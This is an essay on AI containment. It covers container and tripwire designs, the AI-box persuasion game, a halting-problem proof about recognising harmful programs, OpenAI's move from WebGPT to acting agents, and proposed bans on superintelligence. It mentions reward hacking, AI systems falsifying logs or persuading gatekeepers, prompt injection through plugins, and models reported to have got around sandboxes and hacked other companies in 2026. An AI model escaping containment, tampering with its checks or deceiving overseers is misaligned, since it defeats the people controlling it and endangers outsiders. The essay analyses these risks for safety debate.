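In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy expected the first AGI to be an experimental program with faults, which its developers would need to test. A sufficiently capable program could make testing dangerous, so developers would need a safe environment to test it in.

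One example is a program trained only to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. It might discover that interfering with the software that counts the points works better than playing well. The same goal could then lead it to interfere with the computer running the game, and perhaps with other computers. This could happen even if the program had no hostility towards people.

The proposed container is a set of barriers and checks built into the software on which the AI runs. It should do six things:

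- block every channel in or out that the developers did not intend, most obviously the internet
- protect logs and other records of the test, so that the system cannot falsify them
- run checks that shut the system down if it behaves abnormally (Babcock and colleagues call these tripwires)
- make every run repeatable, so that developers can study odd behaviour
- restore the hardware completely after each test
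- prevent experiments that run at the same time, or on the same hardware, from communicating with each other

An air gap meets only some of the six requirements, because a system on a disconnected computer could still tamper with the results of its own test. Babcock and colleagues found no existing software that met all six, but they thought developers could combine existing tools to build software that did.

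The developers would operate the container and decide how much to let through. They might hold ordinary conversations with a weak system, but beyond some level of intelligence they should stop two-way conversation with any system they don't trust. Beyond a higher level, they should handle even that system's logs with great care.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) describe containment as a tool for developing systems with more lasting safeguards, and "not a long-term solution". Two such safeguards would be an AI's ability to learn what people value and its willingness to help its makers correct its faults. They argued that an AGI with both would need no container, but that developers were very unlikely to get them right at the first attempt.

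### What isolation costs

Perfect isolation is easy if nobody needs to use the system. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, suggest burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete, which would make the AI safe but useless. To get a new technology out of it, someone has to receive the design and build it.

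In one thought experiment, the AI may talk to only one person, Alice. If it gives her instructions for a machine that no human could have invented, she will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act in the world through her, even if it never persuades her to release it. The argument is strongest for inventions that nobody can check. If the AI gives Alice a mathematical proof instead, a simple program can verify every step, and she can use the result without trusting the AI.

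Yudkowsky also tested whether a confined AI could talk its way out. He played the AI in a private chat, with another person as its gatekeeper. The gatekeeper stood to lose $20 by releasing him but released him anyway. Other people have repeated the result. These were informal games between humans, so they provide little evidence of how often a trained operator would give in to a real system. But they do show that a person can be persuaded even when they expect the attempt and have money at stake.

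Restricting the information an AI system receives could also keep it from learning human values, which it can only learn from information about what people want. The same information could help it manipulate people. Babcock and colleagues left open whether some selection of it would be enough for a system to learn human values but not enough for it to manipulate people.

They sorted containment measures into three levels by how much they would burden the developers.

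| Level | Burden | Examples | Likely users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, similar to adopting a software library | Firewalls, sandboxes | Researchers who do not expect to reach human-level AI soon |
| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude of cost | Preventing the system from gathering information about its researchers between runs; specialised hardware | Responsible teams that may be close to human-level AI |
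| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers; a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Few, if any, teams under competition |

Earlier work had concentrated on heavy containment measures. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues worried that these were too burdensome for competing projects to adopt, and the next year they predicted that any team using them would fall behind. An awkward container could even make things worse, because a researcher in a hurry might break an essential part of it to get around a limitation. People might also switch off tripwires after too many false alarms.

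### A proof that no program can recognise all harmful programs

Even if researchers could seal a superintelligence in a perfect box, they would still have to decide whether it was safe to let out. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no general procedure can make this decision correctly in every case.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for all programs and inputs. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write another program that runs H on its own text and does the opposite of H's answer. If the answer is "stops", the program runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. H is wrong about this program either way, so H can't exist.

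Alfonseca and colleagues write R for the program of a superintelligent machine and D for its input, the state of the world. They divide containment into two parts. The harming problem is to compute a function Harm(R, D), which returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it wouldn't. The control problem is to block R when Harm returns TRUE and let it run otherwise. They assume that someone has already defined harm precisely, which is a generous assumption.

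Now take any program T and any input I, and build this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    run HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans is a procedure that certainly harms people and finishes in a finite time. T only calculates, in isolation from the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Assume that Harm always gives the right answer in a finite time, for every program and input.
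2. HaltHarm harms people only if it reaches its second line, which happens exactly when T stops on input I.
3. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) therefore returns TRUE if T stops on I, and FALSE if T runs forever.
4. Because T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

For example, T could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. To judge HaltHarm, a guard would have to settle Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that no such number exists. The guard would also have to settle every other question that could be put in this form.

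Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input and carry out at least one harmful action. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

### What the proof leaves possible

The press covered the theorem widely, and some reports made safe AI sound mathematically impossible. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They noted that the core of the argument goes back to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. But engineers routinely prove useful things about particular programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and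 stops is easy to judge.

Alfonseca and colleagues give an example that supports both sides. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes at least as many symbols before stopping as any other program with the same number of internal states. No method can identify busy beavers of every size, but this does not prevent people from settling one size at a time. When the paper appeared, about 40 programs with five states were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

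CSER also suggests that engineers could make an AI easier to check by building it not to run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had doubted that such a restricted machine could help with problems such as epidemics or climate change. Developers of coding agents have mostly done the opposite, letting the agents run programs they have just written. The theorem applies fairly directly to a guard that must judge each of these programs perfectly.

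But a guard can block every harmful program without recognizing every harmless one. It could spend an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless and block the program if it finds none. It would block HaltHarm whenever it couldn't prove that T runs forever. If its proofs were sound and its definition of harm was right, its only mistakes would be to block some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best people can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but the theorem allows all of those errors to be of this kind.

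Such a guard might refuse nearly everything useful. A large language model contains billions of numbers that nobody fully understands, and no one knows how to prove that running one will be harmless. This practical difficulty matters much more than the theorem.

Unplugging a network cable requires no judgement about any program. The paper calls a machine "containable" only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. This definition describes a perfect filter, whereas a sealed box blocks harmless and harmful messages alike. The proof also assumes that the program T can't hurt anyone while it runs in isolation, so it doesn't show whether a physical barrier would hold.

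### Developers connected their systems anyway

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) questioned the assumption, common in this debate, that developers would want to isolate a powerful AI. Sotala wrote that one careful group might contain its system but gain little if another group later released its own. He expected commercial benefit and competition to be among the reasons for release. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) added criminal or terrorist aims and ethical or philosophical beliefs to those reasons, and suggested that a system's creators might even put it in charge of a major corporation.

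Sotala was largely right about the commercial pressure. Yudkowsky and Soares now find the idea that laboratories would keep advanced AI in a box "rather quaint", since AI that can read a customer's email and search the web makes more money. They write that the laboratories are making every effort to connect their systems to the internet. This is slightly overstated, since Codex is offline by default, but users can change that setting, so it is far less restrictive than the sealed worlds proposed in 2010.

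Supporters of partial containment reply that a box doesn't have to hold a superintelligence to be worth building. Turchin (2021) considers confinement a poor solution by itself but argues that, as an additional measure, it could stop some dangerous systems. He models it on nuclear power plants, which have several levels of defence in case one fails. By contrast, Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, calls restricted environments temporary measures "at best" and writes that partial safety does not exist where humanity's survival is at stake.

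The two disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. A barrier that stops nine attempts in ten prevents most of the damage if the danger is that an agent deletes a company's files or leaks a customer's data, but it gives little reassurance if one escape could kill everyone. Several barriers may work better, since three that each failed one time in ten, independently, would all fail together only once in a thousand attempts. The failures are less likely to be independent if a capable system is searching for weaknesses or if every barrier is built from the same software. Babcock and colleagues recommended combining different kinds of mechanisms with alarms, so that developers would have a chance to shut the system down before it got through the last barrier.

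Most barriers that AI developers now use are firewalls and sandboxes, including those that OpenAI's models got around in 2026. Babcock and colleagues classed both as light containment, which they thought could reduce the risk from weaker systems but was unlikely to hold a superintelligence.

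## OpenAI's browsing models, from read-only access to agents that act

In December 2021 OpenAI connected a language model to the web through a browser that lacked most of the usual functions. The model, WebGPT, was a version of GPT-3 trained further to look things up and answer questions. OpenAI chose the limits itself and enforced them through the software around the model. Over the next five years it removed most of them from its products, usually because the products were more useful without them.

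### What WebGPT could do

*WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, describes a text-only browser. At each step the model received the question, its past actions, the quotations it had collected and part of the current page. It had to reply with one of ten commands. Eight let it search Bing, follow a link, go back, find a phrase, scroll up, scroll down, jump to the top or save a quotation. The other two ended the browsing, either to write an answer or to reject the question as nonsense or too controversial. The software ignored anything else the model wrote.

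One question was how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The model searched for that, opened a page on a birdwatching site, saved a sentence about crows giving presents to humans and went back to the search results with 96 actions left. Once it stopped browsing, it had to write its answer from the passages it had saved.

WebGPT had no command for filling in forms, so it couldn't post comments or buy anything. Some other restrictions were meant to protect the experiment. Most of the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", so the team removed all links to Reddit to keep the model from copying the answers.

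The team first had people answer about 6,000 questions with the same browser, and trained the model to imitate them. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. The team used most of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest.

People preferred these answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. WebGPT sometimes relied on poor sources, and one answer included the claim that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

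Nakano and colleagues thought the risk from WebGPT's live web access was very low, since the model could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. A model that could also fill in forms, they suggested as an example, might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If it did this by chance during training and people liked the resulting answers, training would reinforce the behavior.

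They expected the danger to grow and wrote that "as the capabilities of models increase, so should the burden of proof" that web access is safe, including during training. They suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its access, but didn't say what would count as proof or who would judge it. The danger still seemed remote enough that they cited a science fiction novel for the possibility of a capable system widening its own access.

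### How reading a page can change something

WebGPT had what people usually call read-only access, but reading a web page can change it. Browsers mostly send GET requests, which ask for a page, and POST requests, which submit something, such as a completed form. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2021), a specification of how browsers and websites communicate, classes GET as "safe", meaning that the sender is only asking to read and doesn't expect anything on the site to change.

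Whether a GET request changes anything depends on how the site's programmers built the site. They can create a link ending in "page?do=delete" that deletes the page when someone opens the link. The specification requires site owners to block such actions in GET requests, but owners can ignore this rule. The specification also allows for some routine side effects. For example, a server usually logs each visit, and an advertiser may be charged when someone opens its ad.

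Google Web Accelerator showed in 2005 that software could do damage just by fetching pages. It loaded the pages behind links before the user clicked, so that they would seem to open faster. Customers of 37signals, a small software company, then reported that pages were disappearing from Backpack, its online organiser. The company explained in *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on its blog Signal v. Noise, that the tool was in effect clicking every link, including those labelled "delete this". Backpack could show an "Are you sure?" prompt before opening a link, but the tool bypassed it. eWeek also reported complaints about deleted accounts.

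Programmers argued in the comments on the blog post about who was to blame. Some thought 37signals had broken the rules of the web by letting a GET request delete anything. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals replied that pages behind a login had always been safe from automated visitors, and that many programmers had relied on this.

Google's accelerator was dangerous because it worked inside the browser of a logged-in user who had permission to delete things. WebGPT had no such account, and most links on public pages can't destroy much, so its read-only access was fairly safe in practice. OpenAI still acknowledged in its summary of the project that following links "can have side-effects" and said it was working on internal safeguards. An agent that reads pages while logged in as its user poses a risk much closer to that of Google's accelerator, even if nobody has given it permission to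 change anything.

### The dispute over giving models the web

Jacob Hilton, who led the WebGPT project, saw it as a step towards AI systems that rarely state falsehoods. Hilton, in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, considered the objection that such work would encourage researchers to let AI "out of the box". He took the concern seriously but thought the case for it was weak. His argument runs roughly as follows:

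1. As AI systems become more capable, they need less access to the outside world to cause harm.
2. A restriction on access therefore has to be severe to make much difference to safety.
3. Severe restrictions impose large costs on research.
4. Those costs are hard to justify.

He added that it was better to discover risks while the stakes were low. Researchers would learn to assess each project's dangers and could set good precedents. One counterargument was that there might be a period when AI could do serious damage but couldn't yet escape from a sandbox, and that habits formed earlier would make this period more dangerous. He didn't find this persuasive, but he asked for a better version of the argument.

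Hilton proposed one "bright line", at tasks that require side effects in the real world. He believed researchers should think carefully before training models on them. Booking a train seat would cross the line, while looking up the train would not. He hoped to see, within a few years, an assistant that could do almost any text-based job that didn't need such effects.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, attacked the argument in a discussion there in 2022. He agreed that connecting GPT-3 to the web was not dangerous in itself, but objected to the direction of the research, which he described as approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet". In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Habryka thought doing this on the live web would reward models for pursuing goals where their actions had permanent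 effects and people could hardly supervise them.

He accepted that isolation had serious drawbacks but didn't see how this counted against it. If even a little access would let a capable system cause great harm, the natural conclusion was to restrict access heavily, and he thought OpenAI in particular had a duty to lead. He also rejected Hilton's second premise, arguing that even a partial restriction would make it harder for a model to learn how the outside world works or how to manipulate people. And since he knew of almost nobody else training models so directly on the internet, he doubted that OpenAI would lose much by giving it up at the time.

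Habryka's description of the training was partly unfair. WebGPT was scored on predictions of which answers people would prefer, not on any effects its browsing had elsewhere. The team tried reinforcement learning, but it added little, and the best version of WebGPT didn't use it. His point about direction still holds, because later developers could use the same kind of browser with much more reinforcement learning.

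Paul Christiano, who had worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, had told the WebGPT team early on that he thought the risk was very small. He believed that most of the danger from AI came from making models smarter, especially if they pursued aims that people didn't understand or learned to deceive people. He preferred "dumber models doing more useful things". A model without web access would have to be smarter to do the same work, he argued, so withholding access would reduce a small danger but increase a much larger one.

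WebGPT's results suggest that access to good sources can make up for a large difference in model size. Its smallest version, with 760 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), did better on TruthfulQA than the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the smaller model had also learned from human examples and preferences, and the team scored the two models differently, so browsing may not explain the whole gap.

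Christiano also worried that people might build a smart, hostile system and feel safe because it was offline, when a single leak could be catastrophic. He thought developers should instead build AI that would not harm them if it had the chance, and he considered web access minor compared with the other powers a useful system would need. He still favoured several layers of defence, but he expected better security and more thoughtful training to help more than a ban on browsing.

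Another participant questioned the choice between a smart, isolated model and a weaker one that isn't isolated. Intelligence has many parts, and isolation can control what a model knows as well as what it does. A system might be brilliant at chemistry and know almost nothing about computer security or the people running it. This would be hard to achieve with a model trained on much of the web's text, but limiting what a model knows is a reason for isolation that doesn't require a perfect barrier.

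Christiano and Habryka disagreed mainly about how developers would respond to restrictions. Christiano assumed that they would make up for the lost access by building more intelligent models. Habryka hoped that restrictions could slow a dangerous kind of research. Christiano conceded that the best argument against WebGPT was that it was a "cool thing to do with AI" and might attract more people to the field.

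### Plugins and browsing in 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside tools and services. One was a browser that could send only GET requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* explains that this limit ruled out operations such as submitting forms and reduced some safety risks without eliminating them. OpenAI ran the browser separately from its other systems and set it up to identify itself as ChatGPT-User and obey robots.txt.

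A second tool let ChatGPT write and run programs in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the tool less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff", because it didn't want AI-written code to have unintended effects in the real world.

Plugins from other companies had fewer limits. The first partners included Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable and Zapier, a service that connects applications. These plugins were meant to let ChatGPT take what OpenAI called "safe, constrained actions" at a user's explicit request, such as booking a flight or ordering food. The day after the announcement, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out that OpenAI was being inconsistent by disconnecting its code sandbox from the internet for safety while partnering with Zapier to let the model carry out more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 applications.

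He had a point, though the two routes were not quite equivalent. A plugin offered a fixed set of requests, and the user chose which plugins to switch on, while a program with an open connection could have contacted any address. The plugins did end the general rule that OpenAI's models could only read. It is less clear that they crossed Hilton's line, which was about training. ChatGPT learned how to call each plugin from a description that the software added to the conversation, so OpenAI didn't have to train it to place orders with Instacart. Hilton is among the contributors listed under the announcement.

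OpenAI said it made the change because users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out, and because a model that could look things up would be more current and easier to check. It also said it wanted to study the risks in real use by giving people access gradually. Its testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get past safety restrictions and carry out sophisticated prompt injection.

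OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT subscribers access to browsing in May 2023, according to Rappler. It switched the feature off in early July because people were using it to read articles behind paywalls. In a post quoted in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall access flaw*, the company wrote, "We are disabling Browse while we fix this", and said it wanted to "do right by content owners". *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose—again* (Lazzaro, 2023) also mentions concerns about privacy settings.

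The withdrawal shows that OpenAI could cut off its customers' web access within days when it had a reason to. In this case it was in a dispute with publishers, who could identify the harm and complain about it. No similar group was complaining about the risk that Nakano and colleagues had described, that more capable models would misuse their access.

Browsing began to return on 27 September, and website owners could now use robots.txt to block it from their sites. Engadget's *ChatGPT live web browsing exits beta, DALL-E 3 enters beta* reports that within weeks OpenAI had made browsing a standard option for subscribers who used GPT-4, without their having to turn on an experimental setting.

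### Agents that click and type

On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own browser, to subscribers on its Pro plan in the United States. Operator could look at a page, click, scroll and type. Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025) lists tasks such as filling in forms, ordering products and making reservations. OpenAI said in its launch post, which Axios quoted, that the agent would save people time and bring businesses "new engagement opportunities".

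With this release, OpenAI's own browser was no longer restricted to reading. The release also crossed Hilton's line, or came very close. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) says that the company trained the model behind Operator to use the buttons, menus and text fields that people see on a screen, and that the model's reasoning came from reinforcement learning. Some of that training may have taken place on imitation websites, where a mistaken order would do no harm. But the tasks the model was being trained for, such as buying groceries, can't be completed without affecting the world.

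OpenAI replaced the old limit with human supervision. It trained Operator to hand over control when a site needed a password or payment details, and Operator took no screenshots while the user typed them. Operator was also supposed to ask for approval before completing any significant action. Capacity Media's *OpenAI unveils Operator* reports that users could take over at any point.

Operator could submit a form and had learned to ask the user first, whereas WebGPT's software had no command for submitting one. Operator might not ask for approval if it failed to recognise an action as significant or if a malicious page misled it. A similar safeguard had failed against Google's accelerator twenty years earlier, because the "Are you sure?" message protected only against visitors that stopped to answer it. A stronger version would have the surrounding software hold back every order until the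 user approved it, but that software would need a way to identify which of the web's many buttons place an order.

Approval is also a safeguard only if the user pays attention. Someone who has to confirm every small step may as well do the task alone, and after enough harmless requests many people will probably confirm without reading. An agent that asks less often is more convenient, but it has to decide which steps are significant enough to need approval.

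In July 2025 OpenAI built Operator into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent. A note later added to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) says that users could reach it by selecting "agent mode" from a menu, and that the separate Operator site would close. In six months, OpenAI had moved its web agent from an experimental site to an option in its main product.

By late 2026, computer use was an ordinary feature of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026) lists "precise computer use" and clear writing among the strengths of a model released on 26 October. The company offered the model to subscribers on five plans and to outside programmers. Three days later, it increased the amount of agent work included in its more expensive plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

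In June 2026, OpenAI added another feature that let people demonstrate a routine once on a Mac and have Codex repeat it, operating the computer and browser if necessary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes say the feature requires computer use to be available and switched on for the user's account, and that it was not at first available in the European Union, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. They also advise users to keep secrets out of the recordings. OpenAI also connected ChatGPT to people's files on Box, Dropbox and SharePoint, where existing permissions still apply.

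The remaining limits in these products are mostly settings and permissions that users or their employers control. An agent has roughly the same access as its user, except for whatever someone has switched off. The offline sandbox of 2023 has outlasted the read-only browser. Codex is still offline by default, probably because a program can do a lot without the web, whereas an agent can't order groceries without submitting a form.

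### Which arguments have aged well

Hilton's first premise has held up best. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that capable models can do harm even when their developer means to keep them offline. But this doesn't show that isolation isn't worthwhile, because developers whose weak barriers fail can build stronger ones instead of giving up on barriers. For unreleased models in testing, Habryka's answer now looks better. The developer saves money by isolating its models less thoroughly, and outsiders bear much of the damage if the models get out.

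Christiano was closer to right about finished products. Hundreds of millions of people could not have used an offline model to shop or follow current news, and ordinary browsing did not lead to the disasters that some critics of WebGPT feared. The 2026 breach also fits his warning about relying on isolation to contain a system that might try to escape.

But nobody made the trade he proposed. He compared a weaker model with more access to a smarter one with less, and OpenAI then built models that were much smarter and also had much more access. Access can substitute for intelligence only if a developer is willing to stop at a certain level of intelligence, and competition gave OpenAI little reason to stop.

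Habryka predicted that WebGPT would lead others in the same direction. The plugins announcement does cite WebGPT as a motivation, along with similar systems from DeepMind, Meta and Google. But about six months before WebGPT, Meta's researchers had published a model that could search the web, so OpenAI's restraint alone would probably only have delayed browsing agents.

Hilton drew his bright line in a good place, since people can usually tell whether a task requires placing an order or sending a message. However, he only asked researchers to think carefully before crossing it, and he didn't propose that anyone be able to stop them. OpenAI could reasonably say that it had thought carefully, given its testing and the approvals it built into Operator.

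His hope that early access would reveal risks while they were small was partly fulfilled. OpenAI's testers found prompt injection through plugins in 2023, when ChatGPT could do relatively little, but three years later the company still had no complete solution.

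## Calls since 2023 to ban AI that acts on its own

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, the physicist Max Tegmark accused the AI industry of breaking every rule that people had once thought prudent for powerful AI. Tegmark works at MIT and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. One of the rules he listed was to keep AI off the internet. Most later calls left out that rule and sought to ban building certain systems at all.

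### Tegmark's list

Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, gives four rules for powerful AI:

- Don't teach it to write code, because this helps it improve itself.
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power.
- Don't give it a public API, an interface through which anyone's software can use the model, because malicious people could build it into their programs.
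- Don't start an arms race, which rewards speed over safety.

The charge was mostly fair, though it is harder to say who started the race. By then OpenAI's models wrote code, outside programmers could use them through an API, and in 2021 WebGPT had read live web pages.

Tegmark presented the list as a summary of "conventional past wisdom", but the earlier literature only partly supports this. Babcock and colleagues had named the internet as the most obvious channel to block, and Yampolskiy wanted experts to review each question put to a confined AI, a far stricter arrangement than a public API. But they were a small group writing about systems that didn't exist yet, and Christiano had told the WebGPT team that web access posed little risk. The rule about code has less support. Tegmark quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in the 1960s that a very intelligent machine would design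 better ones, but Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the opening story of Tegmark's own book *Life 3.0* (2017), a company keeps its AI off the internet but builds it to be extremely good at programming.

His internet rule, much like Chalmers's ban on outside input, is meant to control what the AI learns. Language models already break Chalmers's ban during training.

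No one enforces the list. As an immediate remedy, Tegmark called for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, which his institute had proposed in an open letter the month before. He noted that neither OpenAI's Sam Altman nor DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had agreed to it. He blamed commercial and geopolitical pressure, writing that "no player can pause alone."

Three years later, in Democracy Now!'s July 2026 interview *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark instead said governments should treat AI companies like restaurants and drug makers, which have to meet safety standards before they sell anything. He also wanted a red line against recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human help. The interview was about the Hugging Face break-in, but a rule about releasing products wouldn't have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI was running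 the agents in an internal test.

### Bengio's AI scientists

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made a more detailed proposal in May 2023. He was worried about systems that plan towards goals. An AI system told to cure cancer has to invent smaller goals, which people may not foresee. One of them might be to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't work on a cure if it were.

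In *AI Scientists*, Bengio suggests getting the benefits of advanced AI from systems that have no goals. He models them on a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never does an experiment. They would study the scientific literature and other data and propose theories that explain them, ideally in language people can follow. People would decide what to do with the theories.

The design has two parts. The "AI Scientist" is a neural network that produces theories in proportion to how probable they are given the data, written P(theory | data). Simpler theories that fit the data well get more weight. A second network learns from the first to answer questions, by averaging over the theories:

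P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The symbol Σ means the sum of the terms for all the theories. Bengio called this second network the "AI Agent" because its answers can guide action. People could use it as an oracle that only answers questions. But if the question contains a goal and the latest sensor readings, it can choose the next step in a plan. He considered the AI Scientist the safest kind of AI, since it doesn't even answer questions directly.

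Bengio wrote that the resulting policy would be a ban on powerful autonomous systems that can act in the world "unless proven safe". His averaging across theories suggests what he might accept as proof. Suppose an agent in a chemical plant is about to open a valve. One theory, with a probability of 95%, is that the tank behind it is empty. Another, with a probability of 5%, is that the tank holds a toxic gas that would hurt someone 40% of the time if the valve were opened. The probability of harm is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If people had set the limit at one in ten thousand, the check would block the action. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would put the probability of harm at zero, and Bengio thought current training methods could produce such systems.

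Bengio described the limit as a quantitative guarantee for each action, which makes it weaker for an agent that takes many actions. If the limit were one in a million and an agent took a million independent steps, each at the limit, the chance of at least one major harm would be about 63%. The guarantee also depends on the network's estimates being right. He expected larger networks with longer training to approach the exact answers, but nobody can easily tell how close a particular network has come.

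Bengio acknowledged that a recipe for safe AI would not stop people from building unsafe AI to gain a military or commercial advantage, or because they wanted machines to replace humanity. He mentioned agreements on nuclear power and human cloning as examples to learn from, but thought a ban would probably take more coordination than countries were used to, and he wondered whether the current world order was suited to it. He did not say who would enforce the ban or what would count as "powerful". For the near term, he favoured independent watchdogs and requirements that companies document their systems and assess the risks before deployment.

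In February 2025 Bengio and several colleagues published a longer version under the name Scientist AI. They broke agency down into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and the pursuit of goals, and argued that the danger comes from combining all three. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. That June Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build it. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the risk that another company's agent is about to do harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high. This was a secondary idea in the 2023 post, but it has become more important because companies have since built agents, and a guardrail is useful even if no government bans them.

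### Red lines

Bengio also met with other scientists in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. He, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao signed the resulting statement, which sets out five red lines. Two of them directly concern what AI systems do over networks. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm. The other three concern seeking undue power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving developers or regulators about whether a system could cross the other lines.

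The scientists asked governments to require registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers to show convincingly that their systems wouldn't do anything the statement prohibited. They also wanted international agreements. The statement was not binding, but it showed that prominent scientists from China and the West could agree on specific prohibitions.

In October 2025 Tegmark's institute published a broader statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and wide scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), an interview about the statement, helps explain why such campaigns no longer concentrated on isolation. The guest said that people could not simply pull the plug on a superintelligence that got out of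 hand, and those who believe this have little reason to campaign for better ways to disconnect one.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought this kind of demand to the US Congress in September 2026. They justified it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had got out of control and hacked other companies. Each company had also promised in some form to stop or delay its work if its safeguards fell behind, but the sponsors said none had taken meaningful steps to honour the promise.

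Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. A system would qualify if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out actions that disempower humanity, such as overthrowing the US government. The first definition is surprisingly broad because it includes systems that are only as good as people.

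A further ban covers systems well short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical analysis by Del Schlangen, explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside a company. The first is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

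A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would enforce all this. Development of advanced AI would pause until the department had written its rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

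Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". ABC News also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill has not become law, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

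Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, whether or not it had done any harm. He also points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the ban would already cover the leading companies' current products. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

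The point about current products is strong, and I expect a court would have trouble with it. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs.

 

The sponsors haven't plainly said that they mean to ban models people already use every day. If they don't mean to, they need to specify how much of each trait a model must have before the ban applies.

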